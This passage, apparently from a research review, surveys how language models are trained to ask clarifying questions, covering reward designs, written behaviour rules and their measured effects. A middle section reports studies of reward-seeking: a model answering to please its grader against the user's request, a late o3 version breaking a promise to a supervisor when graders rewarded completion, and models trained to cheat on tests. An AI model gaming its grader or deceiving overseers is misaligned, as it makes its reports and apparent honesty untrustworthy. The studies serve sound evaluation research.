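| Non-redundancy | *r*₁ = 1 − redundant questions / all questions | Asking for a fact already stated. The report says the build fails with exit code 1, and the model asks which exit code the build returns. |
| Diversity | *r*₂ = 1 − similar questions / all questions | Reusing a template, such as a broad question about versions, for every report. |
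| Answerability | *r*₃ = answerable questions / all questions | Asking about internal details that the user can't observe. |
| Task relevance | *r*₄ = average weight of the questions, by kind of information | Asking about things that make little difference to the repair. |

The final reward is the average of the four scores:

*r* = ¼ (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃ + *r*₄).

A set of questions that scores below 0.5 in either of the first two stages earns nothing in later stages. The order matters because a model can use some failures to raise its later scores. For example, if a model asks four questions that the shortened report already answers, the full report answers them too, so the model would get a perfect score for answerability. The non-redundancy check prevents this by scoring the set 0 and ending the evaluation.

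The diversity check similarly stops the model from relying on safe questions that suit any report. An automated judge compares the questions with each other and with the last two sets the model produced. The weights in the final stage come from the Shapley values and are highest for error information and lowest for external references.

This reward gives no bonus just for asking. All four scores are proportions or averages, so one good question earns as much as three equally good ones. But the formulas divide by the number of questions, so they give no defined score when the model asks none. CLARITI asked nothing about one report, for which GPT-5's questions were all unanswerable. The researchers think CLARITI's choice not to ask was probably a by-product of the staged reward. The training reports all lacked something, so the study doesn't show whether the model would ask nothing when a report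 is complete.

The table gives results on 250 incomplete reports. The agent that repaired the faults was the same throughout, and GPT-5 played the user.

| Source of the questions | Faults fixed | Questions per report | Answerability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | 0 | – | – |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 0.339 | 0.576 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 0.369 | 0.580 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 0.373 | 0.622 |
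| CLARITI before GRPO | 24.2% | 1.5 | 0.382 | 0.583 |
| CLARITI without the answerability stage | 24.4% | 2.5 | 0.341 | 0.613 |
| CLARITI without the relevance stage | 32.0% | 2.2 | 0.390 | 0.596 |
| Complete report, no questions | 41.6% | 0 | – | – |

The agent fixed 92 faults with CLARITI's questions and 89 with GPT-5's. That difference is too small to show that CLARITI's questions were better overall, but CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions. It also asked about error information more often, in about 26% of its questions compared with 10% of GPT-5's.

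Removing the answerability stage eliminated nearly all the benefit of asking. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions are harmful because they clutter the agent's input. Removing the relevance stage lowered the success rate by 4.8 percentage points. The researchers describe what goes wrong without the non-redundancy and diversity stages but give no success rates for versions of CLARITI that lack them, so the evidence for those two stages is weaker.

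The scores don't fully explain the success rates. Before GRPO, CLARITI's questions were about as answerable and relevant as GPT-5's, yet the agent fixed 11 percentage points fewer faults. CLARITI asked only 1.5 questions per report at that stage, so it may have asked too few. Even after training, well under half of its questions were answerable (a score of 0.373).

One report, about unwanted spaces in a PDF, shows the difference in style. CLARITI asked for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output, an example that reproduced the fault, and the relevant software versions. GPT-5 asked, among other things, whether the spaces in an intermediate file were explicit or came from "TeX glue", a detail of the typesetting system that few users could check. CLARITI's questions were easier to answer, but at least two would suit almost any software fault. The diversity stage therefore reduced the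 use of templates but did not eliminate it.

### A bonus as a cure for asking too little

Many models ask too little, so giving them a bonus for asking may be reasonable. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a simulated person to consult and tasks with several missing, ambiguous or contradictory details. On database tasks, GPT-5.4 resolved only 23% of these details by asking. An occasional needless question may be worth accepting to avoid that many wrong guesses.

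Another argument for a bonus comes from how models learn. A reward for correct answers can in principle teach a model to ask, because asking leads to more correct answers on unclear requests, but the model has to ask sometimes before training can reinforce it. If a model asks in 1% of its responses, and training samples five responses per request, about 95% of requests will get no question in any of the five. A bonus can make questions common enough for the model to learn which ones help.

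Li and colleagues, whose reward for raising the probability of the correct answer was described earlier, tested such a bonus on questions about financial tables. After training to imitate example conversations, their 7-billion-parameter model never asked a question. They then added the bonus. When a question was ambiguous, the model gained 0.3 points for asking and lost 0.3 for failing to ask. When the question was clear, it lost 0.3 for asking and received nothing for answering directly. The table shows the results of removing the bonus, the reward for useful questions, or both. The d-prime values are calculated from the two ask rates.

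| Rewards in addition to the one for correct answers | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear | d-prime | Answer quality (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus and usefulness reward | 87.3% | 26.0% | 1.8 | 0.795 |
| Bonus only | 76.3% | 16.7% | 1.7 | 0.744 |
| Usefulness reward only | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.8 | 0.736 |
| Neither | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.5 | 0.683 |

The bonus made the model much more willing to ask and better at telling ambiguous requests from clear ones. It also improved the clarifying questions themselves. Without it, about twice as many attempts to clarify failed, mostly because the model answered its own question or restated the request. This is good evidence that a bonus can work if it depends on whether the request is unclear.

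Only about 16% of the questions in the dataset were ambiguous, so at these rates about six in ten of the questions the fully trained model asked about were clear. A different base model, Gemma 2, did much better with the same method. It asked for clarification on about 81% of the ambiguous questions and 3% of the clear ones, so only about one in six of the questions it asked about were clear.

The other limit appeared in a smaller model, with 3 billion parameters. When trained with the bonus but no reward for usefulness, it learned to ask about as often as the version trained with both, but the quality of its answers after asking fell to nearly zero. Asking without benefiting from it is close to a ritual, even though the bonus favoured the right requests.

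A larger bonus for asking did not always lead to more questions. The model asked for clarification on 68% of ambiguous questions with a bonus of 0.1, 87% with 0.3 and 79% with 0.5. Li and colleagues ran each version only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Forcing a model to ask did much worse than rewarding it for asking. When a prompt made the untrained model ask before every answer, its answer quality fell from 0.312 to 0.177.

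Developers can also build the cost of over-asking into the measure they reward. HiL-Bench uses a score called Ask-F1. Precision is the share of an agent's questions that are about a real gap in the task, recall is the share of gaps that its questions resolve, and

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four out of five gaps has a recall of 80% but a precision of only 8%, so its combined score is 14.5%. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward based on this score. The model got better at asking questions and completed more tasks, including tasks of a kind it hadn't trained on.

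An agent that asks unnecessary questions can still get a high Ask-F1 score. Precision counts every question about a gap as correct, so an agent that asked about each of five gaps in ten different wordings would get a perfect score with 50 questions. The benchmark's tasks also all contain gaps, so a high score doesn't show that an agent will refrain from asking questions when nothing is missing.

A bonus is therefore easiest to defend when training includes plenty of clear requests, the model loses points for asking about them, and part of the reward depends on how the model uses the reply. Someone also has to label which requests are unclear. Li and colleagues note that their bonus depends on the annotators' judgement of this, so a model may work less well for people who phrase their requests differently.

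## Can a written rule about asking change why a model asks?

A bonus can make a model ask more questions, but it gives the model no reason to ask them. Developers can try to supply a reason in writing. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the Model Spec as OpenAI's formal framework for how its models should behave. Anthropic has a similar document for its Claude models, called a constitution. The company published a new version on 21 January 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

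A written rule can affect a model in two ways. Someone can include it in the instructions the model receives with each conversation, in which case deleting the rule removes its effect. Developers can also use it in training, for example by giving it to an automated judge. The model then keeps the behaviour without the text, and the training may also change behaviour the rule doesn't mention. Anthropic intends its constitution partly for use in training.

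### What developers tell models about questions

In the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) warns that an assistant can do harm by acting on a misunderstanding, such as deleting all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". OpenAI therefore advises the assistant to work out which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to "ask clarifying questions as appropriate". This is close to the condition that different answers to a question should lead to different actions.

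An earlier edition of OpenAI's Model Spec has the heading "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists it as guideline-level, so the context or a user's instructions can override it. The heading allows an assistant to state an assumption instead of asking. For example, it can assume that a letter is for parents, say so above the draft, and let the user correct it.

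Neither passage specifies how many questions a model should ask or where it should ask them. Companies that build products on these models can add their own rules, some of which may do so. The table compares four invented rules.

| Rule | What it fixes | How an evaluator can check it | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ask two questions before you write anything." | A minimum number | Count the questions | The request is complete |
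| "Open every conversation with a question." | A position | Read the first response | The user needs help at once |
| "Ask at most one question per message." | A maximum number | Count the questions | Two important details are missing |
| "Ask if the right action depends on something the user hasn't told you." | A purpose | Judge what each request lacks | The model misjudges what it needs |

A maximum number of questions does less harm than a minimum, because a model can obey a maximum without asking anything, while a minimum forces it to find something to ask. If two details are missing and the maximum is one question, the model can ask about the more important detail and state an assumption about the other.

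The rule that states a purpose is the best of the four in theory, but in training it works no better than a quota if the automated judge checks only whether the response contains a question. "As appropriate" is also so vague that two judges could apply it very differently.

### From a narrow rule to a broader character

Anthropic used to give its models a list of standalone principles. It now explains its reasons as well, because it expects a model that has learned the reasons to handle new situations better than one that follows rules mechanically. In the constitution, Anthropic also worries about what a rule can teach a model about itself. If developers train a model always to recommend professional help when someone discusses their emotions, even in unusual cases where this doesn't help, the model may come to see itself as the kind of assistant that puts covering itself ahead of the person's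 needs. The Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* points out that this objection would apply even if the responses were harmless, because it concerns the rule's effect on the model's picture of itself.

The same reasoning can be applied to a rule such as "always ask a clarifying question first":

1. Training includes complete requests, for which the question does nothing for the user.
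2. The model is still rewarded for asking.
3. Training on one behaviour also changes others, because a model's responses depend partly on a general picture of what kind of assistant it is.
4. The picture that best fits a needless question is of an assistant that cares more about looking attentive than about being useful.
5. The model therefore starts to act this way elsewhere, for example by adding warnings that nobody needs.

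The first two steps just describe a badly designed rule. The third has good experimental support. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained models to write insecure code without telling the user, and the models then gave harmful advice on subjects unrelated to programming. Good behaviour can spread too. OpenAI rewarded models for traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios and found improvements on a wide range of other tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results with the open model GPT-OSS-20B after only 100 steps of training. They got much weaker results with other models, and suspect that their training data was not good enough for those models or that newer models had less room to improve. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* claims that training a model to recite particular thoughts or answers tends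 to affect its character well beyond the topic.

The fourth step is much less certain. Insecure code can hurt the person who receives it, whereas a needless question wastes a few seconds, so the question may have little effect on the model's general picture of itself. That picture could also become more flattering, such as one of a thorough professional. Nurses work through forms without becoming indifferent to their patients, partly because they know what the forms are for.

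Some evidence suggests that a stated reason affects what a model learns. When Betley and colleagues changed the training conversations so that the user wanted the insecure code for a class on computer security, the harmful behaviour did not spread. In a related method called inoculation prompting, the training instructions ask for the unwanted behaviour, so producing it doesn't go against them. According to Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, this helps only partly and can still lead to undesirable behaviour in new situations. These experiments, on insecure code and cheating on tests, make it plausible that explaining a questioning rule would limit its side effects, but a direct test would have to use questions.

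### The case for fixed rules

Anthropic accepts that specific rules have advantages, including making a model's actions more predictable in some cases. A fixed rule is also easy to check. A short program can count the questions in ten thousand conversations, but deciding whether each question was appropriate takes a person or a judge who may be wrong.

A fixed rule can also protect a model from its own mistakes. An assistant that decides case by case whether to ask before deleting files will skip the question when it is confident, and sometimes it will be wrong. A rule that it must always get the user's approval makes it ask anyway. Someone could also hide text in a web page telling the assistant that the user has already agreed. OpenAI lists such hidden instructions among the causes of misaligned goals, and a rule without exceptions is harder to exploit this way.

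The Integrity Institute argues that even if Claude can approximate human judgement in narrow cases, whether people should describe this as exercising judgement is a separate question. A developer who doubts that the description fits has more reason to prefer rules that an outsider can inspect.

These arguments support fixed rules where a mistake would be serious and hard to undo, and where the model can easily recognize the situation. Deleting files meets both conditions. There is little reason to require the assistant to always ask who will read a paragraph before correcting it, since that task meets neither. Developers can also explain a fixed rule. "Always confirm before deleting, because you may have misread the request" is as easy to check as the rule alone, and it gives the model a reason that applies even when the user would have said yes anyway.

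### A habit or a way to please the grader

Suppose that after training with a questioning rule, a model asks "Who will read this?" whenever someone pastes in a paragraph. Pasted text came before that question many times in training, so the model could be asking out of habit, without considering how its response will be scored.

The model could instead be asking because it has learned that questions score well. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, call this reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model represents its grader, the process that scores its outputs, and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. "Belief" here means information the model has absorbed and acts on. In one of their examples, the user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones. The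 model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

Both kinds of model earn the same reward during training, but if they learn that graders now prefer immediate answers, the reward-seeking model will stop asking about readers and the model with the habit will continue.

The difference also affects how to fix the problem. Developers can weaken a habit by training the model on many complete requests and rewarding it for starting the task without asking questions. The same training may only teach a reward-seeking model what graders want. It would stop asking needless questions in that setting, but it would still seek the grader's approval, perhaps in some other way.

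A reward-seeking model can also be wrong about what its grader rewards. OpenAI describes how a model might correctly infer that it is in a safety test but wrongly conclude that the test rewards following every instruction, when the right response is to refuse a dangerous one. Similarly, a model might ask a pointless question because it has wrongly inferred that graders like questions, even though nobody rewarded it for asking. A published rule in favour of questions could encourage that inference.

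### Setting the grader against the user

One might try to detect reward-seeking by reading a model's written reasoning, but models can act on information about a grader without mentioning it. One could also state the grader's preference in the prompt, but a capable model may recognize this as a test and do whatever it thinks the tester wants. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the information through training. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describes the procedure:

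1. A language model writes about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides, set in a fictional world where the grader rewards one way of writing code. For example, it might reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python.
2. It writes a matching set in which somebody else, such as the users, prefers the alternative, an explicit loop.
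3. The researchers train one copy of the model on both sets. They train a second copy on documents with the two preferences reversed.
4. They give both copies the same programming tasks and compare how often each uses list comprehensions.

The documents describe only what people and graders prefer, never how AI models behave, so a model can't simply imitate them. If *R*₁ is the rate of list comprehensions when the grader prefers them, and *R*₂ the rate when the users do, then

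grader gap = *R*₁ − *R*₂.

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the second party's. The second party is essential because, in early experiments without one, models tended to assume that everyone shared the preference they had read about. A model that used more list comprehensions after learning that the grader liked them might therefore have been trying to please the user.

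To check the method, the researchers trained one model to favour the grader, one to favour users and one to favour OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to favour users leaned slightly towards the grader, which the researchers attribute to weak training of that model. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, a safety organization, had trained in a way that taught them to cheat on programming tests. Compared with the original models, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

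The main experiment used four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader grew as training went on. When the researchers set users, leadership and a fictional EU law against each other, the gaps changed comparatively little. Training seems to have made the model more responsive to graders in particular, rather than to authorities in general.

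They then tried the method on honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although it could finish the job only with that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of o3 | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
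| Late version of o3 | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version looked very honest when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. An evaluator who saw only the 9% could not have told how much its apparent honesty depended on the grader. A second task, which put the model under pressure to falsify reports, gave a similar result.

The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), vigji tried and failed to replicate the effect with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training. Olmo may not have become reward-seeking, but Højmark and colleagues warn that a negative result on a new model could also come from an unsuitable set-up. They had to revise their own documents and training many times before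 the method worked reliably.

### Why a trait spreads during training

If reward-seeking does grow in some training runs, developers need to know why. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so researchers can test explanations they have mostly argued about in words. A trait could be flattery, reward-seeking or a habit of asking questions.

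One such pressure comes from traits that happen to occur together. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies it with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how the average level of a trait changes between generations. Its main term is

change in average trait = Cov(*w*, *s*) / average *w*.

In biology, *w* is the number of offspring and *s* is the level of the trait. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait tend to have more offspring. For a language model, reward plays a similar role to the number of offspring. In a simulation, the researchers created a trait that was correlated with the quality of an action. The trait became more common when its correlation with reward was positive and less common when it was negative.

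A made-up example shows how this could produce needless questions without any rule or bonus. Suppose a model gives 100 responses to requests that need no clarification. It reads the request carefully in 50 of them, earning 0.9 points on average, and carelessly in the other 50, earning 0.5. Questions don't affect the score, but they appear in 40 of the careful responses and only 10 of the careless ones. Responses with a question therefore average 0.82 points, and those without one average 0.58. If each response became more or less common in proportion to its reward, the share containing a question would rise from 50% to about 59% in one round. Real training is more complicated, but it too tends to reinforce everything in a successful response, including parts that didn't help.

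Variety in training creates another pressure. Van der Weij and colleagues predict that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis from a simple mathematical model, in which reward-seeking can win even if it is very rare at first, provided the training is varied enough. For example, if training has 100 kinds of task and each rewards a different habit, asking about drop-off times earns reward only in letters to parents, so about 1% of the training reinforces that habit. Working out what the grader wants and doing it earns reward in every kind of task.

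Training a model on many kinds of request is a sensible way for developers to prevent ritualized questioning, since it stops the model from learning a few stock questions. If the prediction is right, however, this variety could also make the model more likely to ask questions just to earn the grader's reward. A grader that rewarded only useful questions would reduce the harm, since a reward-seeking model would then ask useful questions too, at least while it expected that grader to score it.

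### Applying the method to clarifying questions

Neither Højmark and colleagues nor van der Weij and colleagues measured clarifying questions, but the contrastive method could be adapted to them fairly directly. One copy of a model would learn, from documents, that graders give higher scores to responses that open with a question, while users would rather have the work immediately. The other copy would learn that graders prefer immediate work, while users like to be asked something first. Both copies would then receive the same complete requests, such as a request to fix three typing errors in a paragraph, and the same requests with an important detail missing.

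The table gives invented ask rates for four kinds of model. The last column is the average for both copies.

| What drives the questions | Complete requests, grader likes questions | Complete requests, users like questions | Grader gap | Incomplete requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A habit | 60% | 60% | 0 | 60% |
| Pleasing the grader | 85% | 15% | +70 points | 50% |
| Pleasing the user | 15% | 85% | −70 points | 80% |
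| Missing information | 3% | 3% | 0 | 80% |

A gap of zero could therefore mean either that the model has a fixed habit or that it asks only when it needs to. The incomplete requests separate these two cases. Real models would probably show a mixture of the two.

A gap of zero could also mean that the model didn't absorb the documents or didn't recall them during the task. The evaluator should ask each copy directly what graders and users prefer, and run the same test on a model deliberately trained to please graders. If that model shows no gap either, the test isn't working.

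Training on thousands of documents about clarifying questions might also make both copies ask more. The honesty experiment had a similar effect. The early version of o3 broke its promise less often after training on either set of documents, perhaps because both sets often mentioned honesty. Subtracting one copy's ask rate from the other's should remove much of this effect from the gap, but both rates would still be too high. A third copy, trained on none of these documents, would show by how much.

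The evaluator should also test more than one setting. Højmark and colleagues note that a model might rely on what usually satisfies users in ordinary chat but reason about graders in tasks that resemble its training. So an assistant could ask sincere questions when writing a birthday rhyme but performative ones when repairing software.

Developers could test what a written rule contributes by training two models on identical conversations in which the assistant always asks a question first. One model's training instructions would contain only the rule, and the other's would also explain what the questions are for. If the model without the explanation had a larger grader gap, or added needless warnings to unrelated work, that would support Anthropic's argument. If the explanation made no measurable difference, developers would do better to focus on what they reward.

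## Can training reward the information instead of the question?

A bonus for asking works best when someone has labelled the unclear requests in advance. Several newer methods instead reward a question for what the user's reply contributes, whereas CLARITI's reward was based on the questions themselves. Under the newer methods, a question should get no reward if the reply adds nothing, however sensible the question sounds.

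### Scoring the next action with and without the reply

*InfoPO*, a training method from March 2026, works much like an automatic answer-withholding test. It scores each turn of a finished conversation in four steps:

1. Take the user's reply and the action the model took next.
2. Calculate how probable that action was, given the whole conversation up to that point.
3. Replace the reply with the words "No information found." and calculate the probability of the same action again.
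4. Credit the difference to the question that drew the reply.

Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. If the next action has *L* tokens, *y*₁ to *y*_L, the reward is

*r* = (1/*L*) Σ [log *P*(*y*ₖ | *h*, *o*) − log *P*(*y*ₖ | *h*, ∅)].

Here *h* is the conversation before the reply, *o* is the reply and ∅ is the placeholder. Each probability is also conditioned on the action's earlier tokens.

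Suppose the calendar assistant asks which meeting with Anna the user means, and she says the job interview. For simplicity, suppose the next action is the single token "interview". If the model gives that token a probability of 95% with the reply and 50% without it, the reward for the question is ln(0.95/0.50), or about 0.64. If the assistant asks who will read the paragraph with three typing errors, the reward is about zero, because the reply doesn't affect the corrections.

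The method scores an action the model has already taken, so it doesn't need a second conversation. Training took about 1.6 times as long on average. The choice of placeholder made little difference, since even random tokens changed the average score by only about 6%.

The extra reward is useful because GRPO compares a group of attempts at the same task, and the model learns only from differences between them. Early in training on τ²-Bench, a set of long customer-service tasks, all the attempts had the same outcome in 76% of groups, so the model learned nothing from those groups. With the information reward, an attempt that asked the right question but failed later can still earn some credit.

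### A gate between information and success

Information is only a means to completing the task, so InfoPO reduces its weight when the task scores are informative. It combines two advantages, which measure how far an attempt or turn scored above its group's average:

*A* = *A*(task) + *β* × *g* × *A*(information), where *g* = 1 / (1 + e^(*σ*/*T*)).

The gate, *g*, depends on *σ*, the standard deviation of the task scores in the group. If all five attempts fail, *σ* is zero and *g* takes its highest value, 0.5. If two of the five succeed, *σ* is about 0.5, and *g* falls by an amount that depends on *T*, which the developers choose. On τ²-Bench they set *T* to 0.05, which makes *g* practically zero. On the other two benchmarks they set it to 0.5, and *g* falls only to about 0.25, so the information reward keeps around half its maximum weight.

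A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model averaged 0.267 over 13 scores from the three benchmarks before training and 0.455 after training with InfoPO, compared with 0.410 for the best competing training method. It averaged 0.400 without the gate and 0.312 with the information reward alone. These averages are rough because they mix success rates with point totals, but they suggest that rewarding information is a poor substitute for rewarding success.

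### How much information a task needs

InfoPO's designers also derive a minimum amount of information for success. If the user has one of *M* equally likely intents, and the model must identify it with an error rate of at most *δ*, the rewards over the conversation should add up on average to at least

ln *M* − *h*(*δ*) − *δ* ln(*M* − 1),

where *h*(*δ*) = −*δ* ln *δ* − (1 − *δ*) ln(1 − *δ*). For eight intents and an error rate of 10%, this is 2.08 − 0.33 − 0.19, or about 1.56 nats. Nats are like bits but use natural logarithms, and 1.56 nats is 2.25 bits. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so the model would need at least three of them. A single question that listed all eight options could also be enough.

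The bound applies to a slightly idealized reward, which averages over the replies the user might have given and doesn't divide by the length of the action. A more serious problem is that the proof counts only what each reply contributes to the next action. Suppose an assistant planning a dinner asks how many guests are coming, then always asks about allergies, and then orders the food. The number of guests doesn't affect the second question, so the first question earns no reward, even though the food order depends on the answer. Such an assistant could succeed every time with a total reward below the supposed minimum.

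The same gap affects training. Many useful clarifying questions come in a series, and InfoPO's reward can undervalue all but the last.

### Testing for vague questions

InfoPO also tests whether its reward favours broad questions that draw long but unhelpful replies. It classes questions as targeted if they ask for something on a predefined list, such as an order number, and as generic if they are openers such as "Could you tell me more?" It then examines the 10% of turns with the highest information reward.

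| | With the gate | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted questions among the highest-scoring turns | 58.8% | 32.3% |
| Generic questions among the highest-scoring turns | 12.4% | 31.2% |
| Average reward for a targeted question | 0.359 | 0.241 |
| Average reward for a generic question | 0.203 | 0.272 |
| Correlation between response length and reward | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Average turns per conversation | 10.4 | 13.5 |

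Without the gate, generic questions earned more on average than targeted ones, and conversations grew by about three turns. The gate limits how strongly training pushes the model to exploit the information reward, but it doesn't make the reward harder to exploit, because the formula is the same in both columns.

The test also misses a common kind of idle question. A request for an order number counts as targeted even if the user has already given it.

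### A change for the worse also counts

The larger weakness of InfoPO's measure is that it credits any change in behaviour, right or wrong. A question earns a high reward even if the reply leads the assistant to rewrite a paragraph it should only have corrected, or if the assistant misunderstands the reply and changes its behaviour as a result.

Only the task score distinguishes helpful changes from harmful ones. But the gate weights information most heavily when the task scores are all the same, including when every attempt has failed.

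A check on τ²-Bench offers some reassurance. Actions that the researchers labelled good earned an average information reward of 0.380, while meaningless ones, such as repeated or invalid commands, earned 0.017. But a command counted as good if it ran and the model hadn't repeated or misused it, so a command labelled good may not have been what the user wanted.

### Measuring progress towards the user's goal

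One remedy is to compare the model's expectations with what the user really wants. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model to watch a customer-service agent and step in with questions. Their reward is the change in the average log-probability of the user's true goal, written out as text:

*r* = (1/*L*) [log *P*(goal | conversation, question, reply) − log *P*(goal | conversation)],

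where *L* is now the number of tokens in the goal. In one of their examples, a customer wants to exchange black sneakers for grey leather ones in size 10 and settle the difference with a particular gift card. The model can ask whether she still wants the exchange. She says yes, which adds nothing, and the average log-probability of her goal slips from −3.26 to −3.32. If the model asks how she would like to pay, she names the gift card and the figure rises to −2.62. The first question therefore earns −0.05 and the second 0.65. Staying silent earns exactly zero, so the model does better to say nothing than to ask the first question.

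This reward is harder to earn with a harmful change, but it counts every part of the written goal, even parts that don't affect the next action. Because it averages over tokens, a question that gets a long card number can earn a higher reward than a question that settles whether the customer wants an exchange or a refund.

The trained model raised the average success rate across five agents from 23.6% to 27.3%, asking about 1.2 questions per task. With an untrained model several times its size, which asked 2.6 questions per task, the success rate was 23.0%. The test had only 165 tasks, so results for any one agent are uncertain.

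Deng and colleagues also trained a version whose reward came from an automated judge of question quality. With one of the agents, it did as well as the main version on shopping tasks, the kind used in training. On airline tasks, it succeeded 8% of the time, compared with 17.3% for the main version and 14.3% for the agent with no questions. This supports rewarding what a reply contributes rather than how good a question looks.

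Li and colleagues use a similar measure, but a frozen copy of the model scores the correct answer instead of the whole goal. When they let the model under training score its own questions, it asked about 23% of ambiguous requests instead of 87%, and answer quality fell from 0.795 to 0.607. They suggest that the scoring standard shifts as the model learns. Self-scoring doesn't always ruin training, since Deng and colleagues also used it and their reward rose steadily.

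### Judging a question by how the conversation ends

Developers can also look at the result instead of the model's probabilities. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) presented an early version of this idea in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*. They suspected that models rarely asked questions because annotators compared responses without seeing what came next. A complete answer that guesses what the user means can then look better than a question.

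One training method simulates several users who make the same request but want different answers. Suppose four people ask who won the football final, and two mean soccer while two mean American football. A direct answer can satisfy only two of them, while asking which sport they mean can lead to the right answer for all four, so the question ranks higher. If all four mean soccer and the model answers correctly, the two responses tie and the method prefers the direct answer, whereas a bonus for asking would favor the question.

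On trivia questions, a Llama 3 model that always asked scored 36.5 after this training, compared with 30.9 after training with an ordinary reward model. The method was less successful at teaching a model when to ask. A Llama 2 model that could choose whether to ask agreed with human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for asking equally often but at random. These models are several generations old.

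Breaking ties is a very weak way to discourage questions. If a question helps one user in a hundred, it wins, although the other 99 also have to answer it. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, put an explicit price on each question and on each word of the answer:

*R* = accuracy − *α* × questions − *β* × words.

The assistant can guess, ask, or list answers for several readings of the request. The prompt states the penalties for asking and for listing answers, so the same model can behave differently for someone driving and someone at a large screen. During training, the researchers simulated many conversations at each penalty setting, found which sequence of actions had the highest average reward, and trained the model on the best examples of that sequence.

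By the break-even rule, the model should learn to ask only when asking raises accuracy by more than the penalty for asking. On ambiguous questions about financial tables, always asking for clarification raised the untrained model's accuracy from 52.3 to 62.7 out of 100, so asking was worth a penalty of 2 points but not 20. On clear questions, asking lowered accuracy from 71.5 to 68.9, so it wasn't worth doing even without a penalty.

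After training, the model asked fewer questions as the price rose, including at prices it hadn't seen before. The untrained model ignored the price on this task, and on trivia it asked more as the price rose. Averaged over all prices, the trained model asked for clarification on about 43% of the ambiguous financial questions and 21% of the clear ones. At some prices, asking was a bad choice even when the question was ambiguous, so not asking wasn't always a mistake.

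### Rewarding questions only when the answer is correct

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning While Asking*, give credit for questions only if the final answer is right. An incorrect answer earns nothing, and a correct one earns *S*. If the model also asked questions, a correct answer earns

*S* + *S* × *E* × *H*,

where *H* is an automated judge's rating of how helpful the questions were, from 0 to 1, and *E* falls from 1 for a single question to 0 at the maximum number. With *S* = 1 and a limit of five questions, a correct answer after one fully helpful question earns 2 points, and one after three such questions earns 1.5.

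This prevents a model from earning points for questions when it gets the task wrong, but it can still reward asking when a request is clear. A correct answer earns 1 point, or 1.3 if it follows a needless question that the judge rates 0.3. Only the judge's ratings keep the model from learning to ask needless questions habitually.

On vaguely worded math problems, the method raised a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy from 15.2% to 32.7%, while the best competing method reached 22.9%. Removing the efficiency reward led to more turns, and removing the helpfulness reward lowered accuracy to 25.1%.

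Chen and colleagues also tested whether the model asked at the right times, using a separate set of ambiguous and clear questions. It chose correctly 60% of the time, compared with 55.5% for GPT-4o, and they conclude that it learned to identify necessary clarifications. But the ask rates for each kind of question show that the model was much more willing to ask and no better than GPT-4o at telling the two kinds apart. It asked for clarification on about 49.5% of the ambiguous questions and 29.5% of the clear ones, a d-prime of about 0.5. GPT-4o did so on about 15.4% and 4.4%, a d-prime of about 0.7.

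### What the methods need in advance

All of these rewards require information that developers have during training but an assistant at work does not.

| Method | A question gains credit when | What the developers must supply |
|---|---|---|
| *InfoPO* | The reply changes the next action | A score for task success, the weight of information and the gate's settings |
| Deng and colleagues | The reply makes the user's goal more probable | The full goal |
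| Li and colleagues | The reply makes the correct answer more probable | The correct answer and labels for ambiguity |
| Zhang and colleagues | More simulated users get the answer they want | Every user's answer |
| Berant and colleagues | It improves accuracy by more than its price | The correct answer and the prices |
| Chen and colleagues | The answer is correct and a judge finds the question helpful | The correct answer and a limit on questions |

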